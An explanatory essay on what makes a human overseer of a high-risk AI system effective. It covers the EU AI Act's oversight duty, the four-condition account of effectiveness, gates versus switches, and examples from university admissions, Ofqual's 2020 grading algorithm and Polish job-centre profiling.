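# What makes a human overseer of an AI system effective

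## What is human oversight of a high-risk AI system, and what is it for?

Human oversight means that one or more people supervise a running AI system to reduce risk, and can influence its operation or effects. For example, a university might buy software that scores each application and recommends to the admissions committee whom to admit. An experienced member of the admissions staff reviews the scores and can replace one, advise the committee to disregard it, or report a fault to the software company.

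That company is the provider, meaning the organization that builds an AI system, or has one built, and then puts it on the market or into use. The university is the deployer because it uses the system under its own authority. Both terms come from the European Union's AI Act, but Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, consider them useful outside that law too. The applicants are the people the system affects, and they have the least say in how the scores are produced even though they have the most to lose from a bad one. The staff member who reviews the scores is the overseer.

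Virginia Tech, a public university in the United States, has come close to this arrangement. Two people used to score each admissions essay on a 12-point scale, and a third stepped in if their scores differed by more than four points. For the 2025–26 cycle, Virginia Tech (2025) replaced one of the two readers with a large language model and called in a second person if the human and machine scores differed by more than two points. Admissions staff still made every final decision. The university's own researchers developed the model in a project led by the psychologist Louis Hickman, according to Virginia Tech's *FAQs* (2025), so the university is both provider and deployer.

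"High-risk" is a legal category, not a measure of how well a product performs. The AI Act applies it to uses that can seriously damage people's health, safety or fundamental rights, such as many in hiring, credit assessment and medicine. Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)* explains that the category also includes systems intended to determine admission to education. The AI Act's *Article 14* requires that people can effectively oversee a high-risk system while it is in use, to prevent or minimise those risks. An amendment delayed the start of this duty for admissions tools from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

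### Who counts as an overseer

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) describes oversight as supervision by someone with influence. The paper uses the term "oversight person" because "overseer" has a troubling connotation in the United States. This person might stop the system while it runs, reverse a faulty decision or adjust parameters. Influence can also extend to whether the system is used at all. The University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill, for example, stopped using automatic essay scoring, according to CNN's *As students rely on AI in college applications* (2026). The reason its spokesperson gave was that applicants' use of AI writing tools had made the ratings less useful, not that the ratings had harmed anyone.

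Later definitions are stricter. According to Schloss Dagstuhl's *Oversight of AI, can it work?*, participants in a 2025 seminar at the German computer science centre reserved the term for systematically prepared people who are in a position to consciously monitor operations and intervene if necessary, so as to substantially reduce AI-induced risks. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), which grew out of that seminar, adds that an organisation has to assign oversight deliberately, and that having a person nearby is not enough. Kevin Baum co-wrote the 2024 paper, the framework from the seminar and, with Laux, the taxonomy, so the broad agreement among these works should not count as independent confirmation.

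The stricter wording makes preparation part of what "overseer" means, so it excludes an untrained employee whom the university has told to watch the scores. The looser 2024 wording counts that employee as an overseer, though probably a poor one. This makes it more convenient for studying why oversight fails, because failed oversight still counts as oversight.

An overseer also differs from a user, such as a committee member who consults the score while deciding on an applicant. Gaube and colleagues separate a "task layer", where people do the work with the AI, from an "oversight layer", where others monitor that work and step in. In their hospital example, software marks suspected bleeding on CT scans of the head. The radiologist or emergency clinician who reads the marks and decides on treatment is a user. The overseers are a senior radiologist who audits the diagnoses and a clinical safety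 officer who watches for a decline in the software's performance.

Baum and Laux distinguish an overseer from other people involved in a decision by asking what would happen without the person. If the process cannot produce a decision until someone acts, that person is a necessary part of the process. An overseer can change or prevent decisions that would otherwise take effect by default. Someone who must click "approve" on every recommendation, and does so without looking, is therefore necessary to the process but oversees nothing. Syracuse University has announced that AI will conduct the first review of applicants' transcripts and that staff will make every decision, according to Higher Ed Dive's *Syracuse University adds AI review to undergraduate admissions*. This establishes who decides, but the chief digital officer's separate promise to keep evaluating the tools is closer to oversight.

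By the same test, the essay readers at Virginia Tech are not obviously overseers either. The first reader must score every essay, which makes that reader a required step in scoring. The second reader steps in only when a fixed rule requires it, and settles a disagreement about one essay without monitoring the model. The university describes the model as confirming the human score, which means the model is checking the reader. The most likely overseers are the researchers who monitor the system, provided they can also change it or have it switched off.

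An overseer does not have to keep intervening. Baum and Laux point out that a reviewer who watches the scores for a whole season and rightly leaves them alone has still done the job, because the reviewer would have corrected a defective score.

The same person can both use an AI system and oversee it. A doctor who makes a diagnosis with the help of AI is often the only person in a position to notice that the AI is wrong. The overseers of a driverless taxi, by contrast, work in a control centre far from the car. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes a newer case that blurs the line between using and overseeing, in which software agents carry out long tasks and ask their own users for approval along the way. Baum and Laux accept such double roles but regard them as a design problem, since the person who runs a process may be too involved in it to criticise it.

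It is less clear when developers count as overseers. A programmer who chose the scoring model's training data before its release was designing it, not overseeing it. Researchers disagree about work done after release. Sterz and colleagues hold that engineering decisions and monitoring system performance are not themselves part of oversight, even if the overseer also does them. Gaube and colleagues include developers who monitor a system in use and retrain it when its performance declines. For Baum and Laux, the answer depends largely on whether someone can inspect the running system and revise the earlier design choice.

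Auditors are also hard to classify. Baum and Laux don't count someone who examines last year's admissions and files a report as an overseer, because those decisions are finished, but they do count someone who reads the logs each week and can change next week's scoring, even though that is too late for the applicants in the logs. The European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU's own privacy watchdog, focuses on real-time oversight in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), because a person can then still intervene before an output takes effect.

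### Why risk reduction comes first

Sterz and colleagues reason that people want oversight to be useful, so its effectiveness should depend on how well it achieves its objective. They choose risk reduction as that objective because they think protecting fundamental rights from risk has recently become the most important purpose in the debate, and because the AI Act states that the aim of oversight is to prevent or minimise risk. They acknowledge that this is a choice and that a different objective would yield a different account of effectiveness.

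The Dagstuhl participants also point out that engineers cannot remove every risk by technical means, and that the Act relies on oversight as a safety net for the rest. Systems with considerable remaining risk will therefore reach the European market partly because someone oversees them. If that person cannot reduce the risk, the system is in use without that safeguard.

The 2024 paper sets aside several other aims, including accuracy, trust, human autonomy and accountability, but treats them as not inherently in conflict with its own. That may be right in general, but in an admissions office, achieving one aim can leave another unmet. A reviewer might raise the average accuracy of the scores by fixing many small errors and still miss that the software marks down applicants from one type of school. Applicants may trust the process more because a person takes part in it, even if that person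 never catches an error.

Protecting autonomy is another purpose of oversight. Ashley Pallie, dean of undergraduate admissions at the California Institute of Technology, told CNN that no formula will choose the right students and that "you do need humans who are reading the humans who submitted their application". This is partly a claim about accuracy, but it also seems to be about who should choose. Someone could think humans should choose even if the software never made a harmful mistake.

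If accountability were the only purpose of oversight, a university could achieve it by appointing someone to take the blame. Gaube and colleagues warn of this outcome, in which people are responsible for harm they have no means to prevent. Something similar happened in the United Kingdom in 2020, when the exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise school grades based on each school's past results. About 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted, and disadvantaged students were disproportionately harmed. Ofqual had set up an external advisory group, but the group had no power to change how the regulator applied the algorithm. The EDPS counts this as ineffective oversight.

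The meaning of "effective" varies with the aim of oversight. The EDPS uses it to cover preventing harm, promoting fairness, and improving the quality and accountability of decisions, and uses "meaningful" for active involvement as opposed to a formality. Sterz and colleagues treat the two words as synonyms and tie both to risk. Their standard is narrower and easier to test, because a reviewer who pleases everyone but prevents no harm clearly fails it.

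### Reasons for doubt

Lawmakers have been quicker to require oversight than to find out whether people can provide it. Ben Green of the University of Michigan surveyed 41 policies from around the world that prescribe human oversight of government algorithms. Some, such as the EU's data protection law, restrict decisions made by a machine alone, while others, such as a Canadian directive on automated decisions, require room for human discretion. The policies depend on people being able to oversee the algorithms, but the evidence suggested to Green that they cannot, at least not in the way the policies require. Sterz and colleagues also report his worry that oversight can lend legitimacy to flawed systems, and his proposal that institutions should have evidence that people can oversee a system before requiring them to do it.

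Green's survey dates from 2022 and concerns governments, so its findings may not apply to a well-resourced hospital or university today. But the critics draw on broader research, which shows that some people rely too much on automated outputs and miss mistakes, while others trust their own judgment too much and overrule outputs that were accurate or fair. Researchers have not found a reliable way to combine a person and a system so that the pair makes better decisions than either would alone.

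Results are better in some studies, where human operators have caught errors by automated systems. Sterz and colleagues also cite a method in which the software proposes a set of answers that contains the right one with at least a chosen probability. If the set has only one answer, the software decides; if it has more, a person picks from the set. On certain tasks, restricting people to the proposed set made the joint decisions more accurate. But the person in that design is a gate, in Baum and Laux's sense, so the result supports dividing work between people and machines and is weaker evidence about supervision.

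Working conditions also make oversight harder. Overseers often have many cases and a tight schedule, Green told the *Financial Times* (Ford School, *In the Media*, 2025). Virginia Tech, for example, received 57,622 first-year applications for 2025, each with four short essays. A human reader takes about two minutes per essay, while the university's AI tool can process about 250,000 essays in under an hour, according to Gecker (2025), in *After mass AI college-cheating freakout, many admissions offices are using it*. Rechecking a tenth of the essays at the human pace would take one person about 770 hours, or nineteen full working weeks. The university hoped to use the tool to send out decisions a month earlier.

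Organisations often install AI because they expect it to outperform their staff, and then ask the staff to supervise it, an irony that Sterz and colleagues take up from the critics. Juan Espinoza, who manages enrolment at Virginia Tech, told Gecker that people have good days and bad days, but "The AI does not get tired." The people assigned to watch it will still get tired. The same situation occurs in parts of medical diagnosis.

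Oversight can still be useful. Software that outperforms people on average can mishandle an unusual application that an experienced reader would judge correctly. Supporters of oversight hope that people will catch such errors and bring a better grasp of ethical considerations and social norms. But a reviewer who only repeats the software's task, more slowly and less consistently, is unlikely to add much. The overseer has to notice what the software got wrong and be able to act on it in time, and appointing someone to the role doesn't ensure that they can do either. Sterz and colleagues propose four conditions under which a person in this role can reduce risk, a practical matter for any university, hospital or employer about to fill the post.

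## What four conditions make an overseer effective?

Suppose an admissions reviewer has to prevent one unfair rejection. The software has given an applicant a very low score because her school issues written reports and no grades. Some action open to the reviewer must be capable of changing the applicant's prospects. The reviewer must also realise that the score is faulty and know which action would help, be able to carry that action out, and want to. Sterz and colleagues build their account of effective oversight on this line of thought, and they define each requirement:

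- Causal power: the agent is able to bring about "a sufficient causal connection" to whatever part of the world is at stake.
- Epistemic access: the agent has "sufficient knowledge of their decision situation".
- Self-control: the agent can decide for any path of action in that situation and, having decided, follow through with it.
- Fitting intentions: the agent has intentions that fit their role, or some other relevant standard.

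A fifth definition joins them together. An overseer is effective if and only if they have causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions.

The wording is general because Sterz and colleagues think it could apply to many other jobs in building and running AI. For an overseer, the part of the world at stake is the system or its effects, above all the risk. They draw the overseer's decision as a branching diagram, with the overseer at the root, a branch for each possible action, and a consequence at the end of each branch. Causal power requires a branch that leads away from the harm, and epistemic access requires knowing which branch that is. An overseer with self-control can take any branch, and one with fitting intentions will try to take the right one.

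Sterz and colleagues reason that a person can usually avert risks reliably only if all four conditions hold, which makes the conditions necessary. Their definition uses "if and only if", which makes the conditions sufficient as well. They propose this second half without arguing for it separately, so it is less well supported.

The four conditions can be grouped differently. Langer, Dachselt and colleagues' report of the 2025 Dagstuhl seminar, *Challenges of Human Oversight*, summarises a talk in which Markus Langer and Sarah Sterz listed three, apparently by combining causal power and self-control into "control and power". Keeping those two separate is useful in practice, because a drunk reviewer with full access rights and a sober reviewer with none both fail to help the applicant but need different remedies.

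### Taking away one condition at a time

Without causal power, the reviewer can foresee the unfair rejection but can't prevent it. The override box might accept her correction while the committee keeps using a list the software exported the night before. Sterz and colleagues call this a pseudo-option, and their examples are a stop button that doesn't work and a workplace that ignores the overseer's actions by default. An unattractive option still counts as real. Suspending the software a week before decisions go out would be expensive and embarrassing for the university, but it would stop the unfair scores.

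A reviewer who can replace a score has no reason to do so if she doesn't know that the software treats missing grades as bad grades. She doesn't need to understand how the model works internally. According to Sterz and colleagues, an overseer can be unsure or even ignorant about some things, as long as they know enough to achieve the objectives of the role. For some risks, this includes social and cultural knowledge. For example, a reviewer who has never heard of schools without grades may well accept the low score.

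It is harder to find a case where only self-control is missing. In Saarland Informatics Campus' *Experts formulate “AI ground rules” for human supervision*, Sterz gives the example of a person who has already gone through 200 applications in a day and might make mistakes with the 201st. But someone that tired will probably also miss the fault, and so lose epistemic access too. Sterz and colleagues accept this overlap and suggest that an overseer often needs self-control before they can have knowledge or power at all. A clearer case is a reviewer who has seen the fault, knows the remedy and means to apply it, but has a seizure before she can act. Self-control doesn't require slow deliberation. Sterz and colleagues think that someone who slams a factory robot's stop button milliseconds before the robot would injure a worker has made a real decision.

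An effective overseer also needs fitting intentions. Sterz gives the example of the film villain Dr Evil, who would be an ineffective overseer even if he were sober, well rested and good with computers. A more realistic example in the paper is a racist who oversees an admissions system and overrides its output whenever it ranks people of colour highly. Unmotivated staff also fail this condition. The overseer should intend to reduce risk while giving suitable weight to the interests of users and others, so a reviewer who would cancel a whole admissions round to prevent one unfair score presumably doesn't qualify.

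There are exceptions, but they do not seriously weaken the argument. A careless or hostile reviewer will sometimes avert a harm by accident, so the argument needs the words "usually" and "reliably". Teams complicate it more. At a university, a researcher who tracks the statistics might be the only person to notice that applicants from ungraded schools do badly, and the dean might be the only person who can switch the software off. Neither meets all four conditions, but together they can reduce the risk if they talk to each other. Gaube and colleagues think effective oversight may often require such a division of work. The four conditions therefore look necessary for someone who oversees a system alone. In a team, different people can meet different conditions, but they must also communicate with each other.

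### Meeting all four conditions and still failing

The reviewer can meet all four conditions and still fail. She may be able to change the score, know that it is wrong, be wide awake and want to fix it, but save the corrected score in the row of the applicant above. The unfair rejection then goes out anyway. This mistake doesn't mean she lacked self-control, which is defined as the ability to follow through on a decision. She has that ability even though she failed this time, since she has made the same kind of correction properly hundreds of times.

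Bad luck can have the same result. She saves the right score in the right row, and a server fault wipes out that night's changes. A defender of the definition might reply that she had no causal power that night, because her correction could not reach the committee. But if every failure is taken afterwards as proof that some condition was missing, the conditions are sufficient only by stipulation, and nobody can tell in advance whether a university has appointed an effective overseer.

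It seems better to treat the conditions as lasting capacities. Someone who has them is likely to reduce risk over time, but may still fail to prevent a particular harm. A university that wants protection against slips needs something besides a good overseer, such as a confirmation screen that shows the applicant's name or a second person to check the corrections.

### Judging oversight by its results

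Gaube and colleagues instead assess effectiveness by how much oversight reduces the likelihood and severity of harms from the system's operation. They describe three increasingly demanding ways to reduce these harms, which they call handover, error detection and synergy.

In a handover, a person takes over when the system fails or reaches the limits of its competence. If the admissions software can't process a foreign transcript, for example, it might pass the application to a reviewer, who has to understand the situation well enough to take over safely. In error detection, the reviewer has to spot a faulty score and decide whether to override it. Her success depends on how detectable the errors are, how capable she is and whether the available interventions work. Synergy also requires her to leave sound scores alone, so catching every faulty score isn't enough if she spoils many good ones.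 Ideally, she judges well enough that she and the software together do better than either would separately.

The two definitions can classify the same person differently. Suppose two reviewers, Ana and Ben, each work for one season. Ana meets all four conditions. Only two seriously unfair scores come up, and she tries to correct both, but she enters one correction in the wrong row and a server fault deletes the other. Ben likes applicants from his home region and raises all their scores. The software happens to mark that region down, so he prevents thirty unfair rejections without knowing it. If effectiveness is measured by harms averted, Ben is the effective overseer. Under the 2024 definition, Ana is, because Ben has neither the knowledge nor the intentions that the role requires.

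A university choosing between them for next year should choose Ana. The outcome definition can support that choice too, because it includes the likelihood of harm as well as the harm that occurred. Over many seasons, Ana would make unfair rejections less likely, while Ben's favouritism would eventually cause some. Including likelihood also means that a vigilant reviewer who rightly changes nothing still counts as effective.

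Results can also mislead if nobody asks what would have happened without the overseer. In *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), 274 people monitored a simulated delivery drone through ten critical situations. Six actions appeared each time, and supporting software left six, four, two or only one selectable, depending on the group, and greyed out any others. Over the first nine situations, people with a single selectable action were the most accurate, and accuracy did not differ significantly among the other groups.

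Good results show that an overseer is effective only if they are better than those of the same system running unsupervised. Taking away people's choices improved their accuracy, but the one action that the software left was always the correct one, so a program that carried it out automatically should have done at least as well. In the tenth situation every action led to a crash, so nobody could prevent it, including the people in the single-action group.

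Some of the people who proposed the capacity definition have since moved towards defining effectiveness by outcomes. At the Dagstuhl seminar, a working group of six, four of whom co-wrote the 2024 paper, proposed that oversight is effective only when it sufficiently reduces the risks. According to Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, the group treated the four conditions as factors that affect effectiveness. Gaube and colleagues similarly list an overseer's authority, skills and willingness among the preconditions for a successful intervention.

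This arrangement seems more useful because a university can use the four conditions to decide what to provide before the season starts, and the results to find out whether it was enough. Experiments can then test how strongly the conditions affect the results.

### A worked example

A constructed calculation shows how the conditions and the results connect. Suppose the admissions software produces 50 harmful outputs in a season. The reviewer recognises 70% of them, or 35. She is able to act in 80% of those cases, which leaves 28, and willing to act in 95% of those, which leaves 26.6. Her intervention works in 90% of the remaining cases:

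50 × 0.70 × 0.80 × 0.95 × 0.90 = 23.94

She averts about 24 harms, and 26 get past her, although none of the individual percentages looks disastrous. All of them are invented.

Recognition represents epistemic access, the ability to act represents causal power and self-control together, and willingness represents fitting intentions. The final 90% allows for slips and bad luck, which can affect even people who meet all four conditions. Because we multiply the steps, a zero at any step makes the total zero, which reflects the claim that each condition is necessary.

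A university can use the same calculation to decide where to spend its money. If the reviewer were willing to act every time, she would avert only about one more harm. If she instead recognised 90% of the harmful outputs rather than 70%, she would avert about 31 harms in total. A reviewer who recognises 35 harmful outputs cannot deliberately prevent more than 35 harms, however well everything else works.

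Each percentage applies only to the cases that passed the previous step, which matters when measuring them. Suppose the university measured recognition and ability to act separately, each across all 50 outputs, and found 70% and 80%. Multiplying these gives an estimate of 28 outputs that the reviewer both recognises and can act on. The true number could be anywhere from 25 to 35, depending on how often both failures affect the same output. It will be near 35 if she tends to miss things on the same afternoons that she runs out of time.

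The calculation also leaves out the sound outputs. If the software also produced 950 of these and the reviewer harmfully overrode 2% of them, she would cause 19 new harms, reducing her net contribution from 24 to 5. The calculation ignores severity too, although 24 slightly unfair scores may matter less than the university wrongly rejecting one applicant.

### Competence, degrees and thresholds

Competence is not a separate condition, although an incompetent reviewer is plainly a bad overseer. Sterz and colleagues define competence at a task as, roughly, knowing how to accomplish it and being able to do so. Epistemic access already covers the knowledge, and causal power and self-control cover much of the ability, so a fifth condition would count the same things twice. In their view, competence makes an overseer more likely to gain and keep sufficient knowledge and self-control, and to use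 their power in the right way. But a competent overseer who doesn't meet the conditions is still ineffective, such as an experienced reviewer whom the university has locked out of the scoring system.

Effectiveness comes in degrees, since reviewers differ in how much they know about the software and how much power they have over it. But laws and much of the research treat oversight as either effective or not. Sterz and colleagues accept this usage and take "effective" to mean effective *enough* for the context. They compare the AI Act's requirement to a minimum level that oversight has to reach, but don't specify how high that level should be.

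The definition also has no rule for combining the four degrees into one. It doesn't settle whether a reviewer who understands the software thoroughly but can only send notes to the committee is more effective than one who barely understands it but can suspend it at any time. In the chain calculation, a strength can compensate for a weakness, because 70% recognition with 80% ability to act gives the same product as 80% recognition with 70% ability to act. If each condition had a separate minimum instead, a reviewer who fell below the minimum for knowledge would fail no matter how much power she had.

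### Is the definition too vague?

The definitions depend heavily on the words "sufficient" and "fitting", which leaves open how much knowledge is sufficient and who decides which intentions fit. Sterz and colleagues say the vagueness is deliberate, calling it an "essential feature" because contexts differ. A person who works beside a factory robot might need a stop button or manual control. Someone overseeing an admissions tool might only need to be able to disregard its output and report possible problems to the provider. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, add that overseeing autonomous vehicles may take sustained vigilance over long periods, while overseeing hiring or credit scoring may take training in ethical reasoning.

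That explains why the definition contains no number, but not how to choose one for a particular context. Langer, Lazar and Baum describe the danger in writing about regulation. Without concrete standards, virtually any arrangement could count as compliant, and an organisation can afterwards justify whatever it did as the best possible option. Langer and Baum both worked on the 2024 paper, so this is not a hostile criticism.

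The definition is still clear enough to exclude the reviewer whose override box does nothing and the one who sabotages applicants. It is less clear about intermediate cases, such as a reviewer who recognises 70% of harmful outputs. Sterz and colleagues come close to resolving these cases when they write that overseers have enough epistemic access as long as they know enough to achieve their objectives. The objective is to reduce risk, so overseers know enough if their knowledge allows them to reduce risk sufficiently. On this reading, the thresholds in the capacity definition depend on the outcome definition.

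This is progress, because researchers can at least try to measure a reduction in risk, but somebody must still decide how large the reduction should be. Baum and Laux acknowledge that there is no ground truth for "safe enough", and the lawyers at the Dagstuhl seminar concluded that any threshold of sufficient oversight requires a normative judgement. A university should at least put that judgement in writing before the season starts, when there are no results yet to fit the standard to.

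### What helps and hinders an overseer

To make the definition more practical, Sterz and colleagues list sixteen factors that usually help or hinder an overseer, and link each to particular conditions. They don't claim the list is complete.

| Group | Factor | Usual effect | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical design | Intervention options | Helps | Causal power |
| Technical design | System adaptability | Helps | Causal power, epistemic access |
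| Technical design | System understandability | Helps | Epistemic access |
| Technical design | Interpretability of inputs and outputs | Helps | Epistemic access |
| Technical design | Preselection of outputs to review | Helps | Epistemic access |
| Individual | Training | Helps | All four |
| Individual | Domain expertise | Helps | Causal power, epistemic access |
| Individual | Conscientiousness | Helps | Epistemic access, self-control, fitting intentions |
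| Individual | Exhaustion | Hinders | Epistemic access, self-control, fitting intentions |
| Individual | Motivation | Helps | Epistemic access, self-control, fitting intentions |
| Individual | Automation bias | Hinders | Epistemic access, self-control, fitting intentions |
| Environment | Adequate job design | Helps | Epistemic access, self-control, fitting intentions |
| Environment | Role conflicts | Hinders | Fitting intentions |
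| Environment | Independent thinking | Helps | Epistemic access |
| Environment | Accountability | Helps, but can also hinder fitting intentions | Epistemic access, self-control, fitting intentions |
| Environment | Time pressure | Hinders | Causal power, epistemic access |

System adaptability means that the overseer can adjust how the system works, for example by making it slow its outputs or display more information. Preselection means that a tool filters out cases that need no review, such as applicants the software has clearly assessed fairly. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a system's output instead of looking for information oneself. Independent thinking is in the environmental group because an organisation can encourage it, for instance by withholding the software's score until the reviewer has formed her own opinion.

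Accountability is the only factor that can both strengthen and weaken the same condition. A reviewer who expects to explain her conduct may pay closer attention and take her duties more seriously. But if she has to file a report after every override and doubts she can justify overriding a score, she may leave a wrong score unchanged.

Fourteen of the sixteen factors affect epistemic access, but only training affects all four conditions. None of the five technical features affects self-control or fitting intentions. If that is right, a software company can give overseers power and information, but the university that employs them has to support their attention and motivation.

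This mapping of factors to conditions may be wrong, because its links are largely untested. Sterz and colleagues drew on existing research about several of the factors, but they worked out the mapping by reasoning. They acknowledge that some factors affect different conditions in different contexts, and that parts of the mapping need considerable empirical research.

Later work gives some reason to doubt the gap under technical design. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) examines how a user interface can support oversight, and treats sustained motivation and engagement as part of maintaining fitting intentions. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), Faas, Dargasz and colleagues changed the interface for eight tutors overseeing an AI learning assistant at a university. The tutors found the work more stimulating with a new feature that let them filter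 the conversations and choose which to review. Eight people are too few for a statistical test, and finding a task stimulating is not the same as intending to reduce risk. Still, this evidence comes from people doing the job, which is unusual in this field. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues observe that most earlier research on overseers' work proposes design requirements without testing them.

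## Can the overseer change the outcome?

To change the outcome in practice, an overseer needs a control that works, the time and authority to use it, and an organisation that acts on the result. If any of these is missing, the overseer may be unable to prevent a harm they can see.

### A stop button and an override

The right control depends on how the harm happens. A factory robot can injure a worker within milliseconds, and nobody can undo the injury, so a single button that stops the arm is a sensible control. An admissions score harms nobody until the committee acts on it, which may be weeks later. A stop button would also delay every applicant whose score was fine, so the reviewer mainly needs to be able to replace or disregard one score.

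The two controls also fail in different ways. A stop button acts almost directly on the machine, and anyone can test it by pressing it. An override works only if the software saves the new score, the committee's list includes it, and the committee members take it seriously. If the university's test ends when the new score appears on the reviewer's screen, it covers only the first of these steps.

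An override also corrects only one score, so if the software marks down everyone from schools without grades, the reviewer has to correct each of these applicants' scores until someone fixes the fault. This is presumably why Sterz and colleagues pair the override with a way to report problems to the provider. For other systems, they mention controls such as undoing an action, taking over manually, or starting an emergency protocol that puts the system into a safe mode.

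### Options that only look real

We can tell a pseudo-option from a real one by asking what would happen if the overseer used it. The drone operators described earlier had up to six actions, but none of them could prevent the final crash, so the number of buttons doesn't show whether an overseer has a real option. An option can also be real even when using it is foolish. In an example from Sterz and colleagues, someone presses a stop button for fun and halts a whole production line.

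The same option can let an overseer reduce one risk but not another. Suppose the university collects reviewers' objections in a mailbox that someone reads each September. An objection sent in February won't help this year's applicants, but it might lead to better scores next year.

Threats from an employer are harder to classify. The EDPS reports that in a Polish scheme for sorting unemployed people, some local managers discouraged or prohibited clerks from making overrides because the managers feared scrutiny from higher authorities. If a manager reversed every override, the clerk had only a pseudo-option. If the override stood but the clerk got into trouble for it, overriding was a real but unattractive option, and the clerk had causal power on a literal reading of the definition.

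That reading seems too generous to the employer. It implies that a clerk who would lose her job for correcting a profile has all the power she needs, and that her intentions are at fault. The EDPS instead treats fear as a limit on the operator's authority, and holds that people can exercise agency only if they don't fear repercussions from their organisation for overriding the system. *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, a 2025 conference paper, similarly includes both authority and competence in its definition of intervention. Whether we class the problem as one of authority or of intentions, the employer is the one who can remove the threat.

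### Enough time to act

Time pressure can prevent an overseer from changing the outcome even when the control works. Sterz and colleagues describe an override button that disappears after a split second, before the overseer can press it. A poor interface has a similar effect because the overseer spends the available time looking for the right control. The EDPS describes how pilots of the Boeing 737 MAX struggled or hesitated to override an automatic system that pushed the aircraft's nose down. They had too little training and information about the system, which contributed to two fatal crashes in 2018 and 2019.

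An overseer may also have enough time to correct any one case but not all of them. Suppose the admissions scores arrive at noon and go to the committee at five, and the reviewer needs fifteen minutes to check and correct each score. She can correct at most twenty. If forty are faulty, she could prevent any particular unfair rejection, but at least twenty faulty scores will still reach the committee.

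The university can give her more time by slowing the software down or holding back its scores. This may be unpopular, because organisations usually install such systems to make decisions faster. In some uses, even a prompt correction comes too late. The EDPS gives the example of software that identifies people for arrest and search. An officer may review the case and release an innocent person, but only after the arrest.

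### Gates and switches

Whether an overseer can act in time depends partly on what happens if they do nothing. Baum and Laux use their test of what would happen without the person to distinguish a "human in the loop" from a "human on the loop". They call a person in the loop a gate, because no decision takes effect without them, and a person on the loop a switch, because they can change or stop a process that otherwise runs without them.

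Baum and Laux use a well-known scale of automation, published in 2000, to illustrate the difference between approving and vetoing a computer's suggestion. At level five, the computer carries out its suggestion if a person approves. At level six, it carries out the suggestion unless the person vetoes it within a limited time. They argue that the person's causal role changes in kind between these levels, although the scale presents the change as one more step towards automation. If the person falls asleep, nothing happens at level five, but the suggestion goes ahead at level six.

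One person can be both a gate and a switch, as their example of a self-driving car makes clear:

- The car can't change lanes until the driver confirms, so the driver is a gate for lane changes.
- The car chooses its own route around traffic, but the driver can override it, so the driver is a switch for routing.
- The car brakes in an emergency too quickly for the driver to correct it. The driver has no useful power at that moment, although someone may be able to adjust the brakes' sensitivity in advance.

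It therefore makes little sense to ask whether the driver can control "the car". We have to say which decision we mean.

An overseer can intervene during a decision or after it. Baum and Laux place the boundary between the two at the moment an output takes effect, however long that takes. If the university holds its scores for two weeks while a reviewer checks them, she is still intervening during the decision. Once the letters have gone out, she can help only later applicants, for example by having someone adjust the software's settings or retrain it.

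When a fault keeps recurring, later intervention can still prevent more harm overall, because one software change may replace a hundred overrides. But it cannot undo an injury that has already happened, such as a robot crushing someone's hand.

According to Baum and Laux, an overseer can intervene not only on the output but also on the AI system, a person who works within the process, that person's tools, or the surrounding organisation. An admissions overseer might suspend the scoring model, correct a committee member who misreads the scores, redesign the screen that misled them, or persuade the dean to move a deadline.

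### Why a compulsory click is not enough

Many organisations require a person to approve each output. This makes the person causally necessary for every decision, but it doesn't ensure that they check any of them. As Baum and Laux point out, someone who approves everything without looking is not overseeing the system.

Sterz and colleagues also make a stronger claim, that an overseer as such is never a necessary link in the default process. This is harder to accept. Suppose a reviewer has to approve every rejection, reads each file carefully and refuses to approve the unfair ones. She reduces risk and seems to have causal power in their sense. Requiring her approval can even be safer than only giving her the power to stop rejections, because if she is ill, the rejections wait for her instead of going out unchecked.

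Baum and Laux can reply that she is both a required signatory and an overseer who watches the process critically, though combining these roles can create conflicts. This reply is consistent, but it means that where the signature comes in the process doesn't settle whether the signatory is overseeing anything. Their weaker claim is enough for most practical purposes, since it means a university can't prove it has oversight by pointing to a compulsory click.

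Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, would drop the talk of loops, though they accept it for remotely controlled robots, where information travels from the sensors to a controller and commands travel back. A decision system usually has no such return path. For example, an admissions decision doesn't go back to the sources of the applicant's data. They think that companies and commentators use the phrase "human in the loop" to make a system sound safe without explaining what the person does. This criticism doesn't affect the distinction between gates and switches, which depends only on what would happen without the person, although Baum and Laux keep the loop labels.

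### What watching contributes

Sometimes an overseer reviews an output, judges it sound and leaves it alone. If the output would have taken effect anyway, the overseer has made no causal difference to it. Baum and Laux still think the overseer has contributed something, because the overseer has certified the output and would have stopped a defective one. They regard this readiness to intervene as a large part of effective oversight.

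Causal power is an ability, so an overseer can have it without using it, just as a lifeguard can rescue swimmers even on a day when nobody needs rescuing. Until something goes wrong, the logs of a watchful reviewer may look exactly like those of a reviewer who never opened the files, so counting interventions is an unreliable way to judge oversight.

### How often people override

From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used software that sorted unemployed people into three groups, based on 24 pieces of information from registration and an interview. The group determined what help a person could apply for. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* reports that about 30% of people fell into the third group, which job centres offered little in practice. Clerks could overrule the software's decision about which group a person belonged in.

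Staff at Polish labour offices rarely overrode the system. According to early statistics in an AlgorithmWatch article by Jędrzej Niklas, they refused its result in just under one in a hundred cases. *Time to Question if We Should* (Delobelle, Scott and colleagues) gives an acceptance rate of 99.4%, taken from a 2015 report for Fundacja Panoptykon, a Polish digital rights organisation. The report used interviews and statistics from 100 labour offices. Niklas co-wrote it, so the two figures probably come from the same data. *When a Human Says "No" to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022) gives a higher rate of corrections, but still below 4%.

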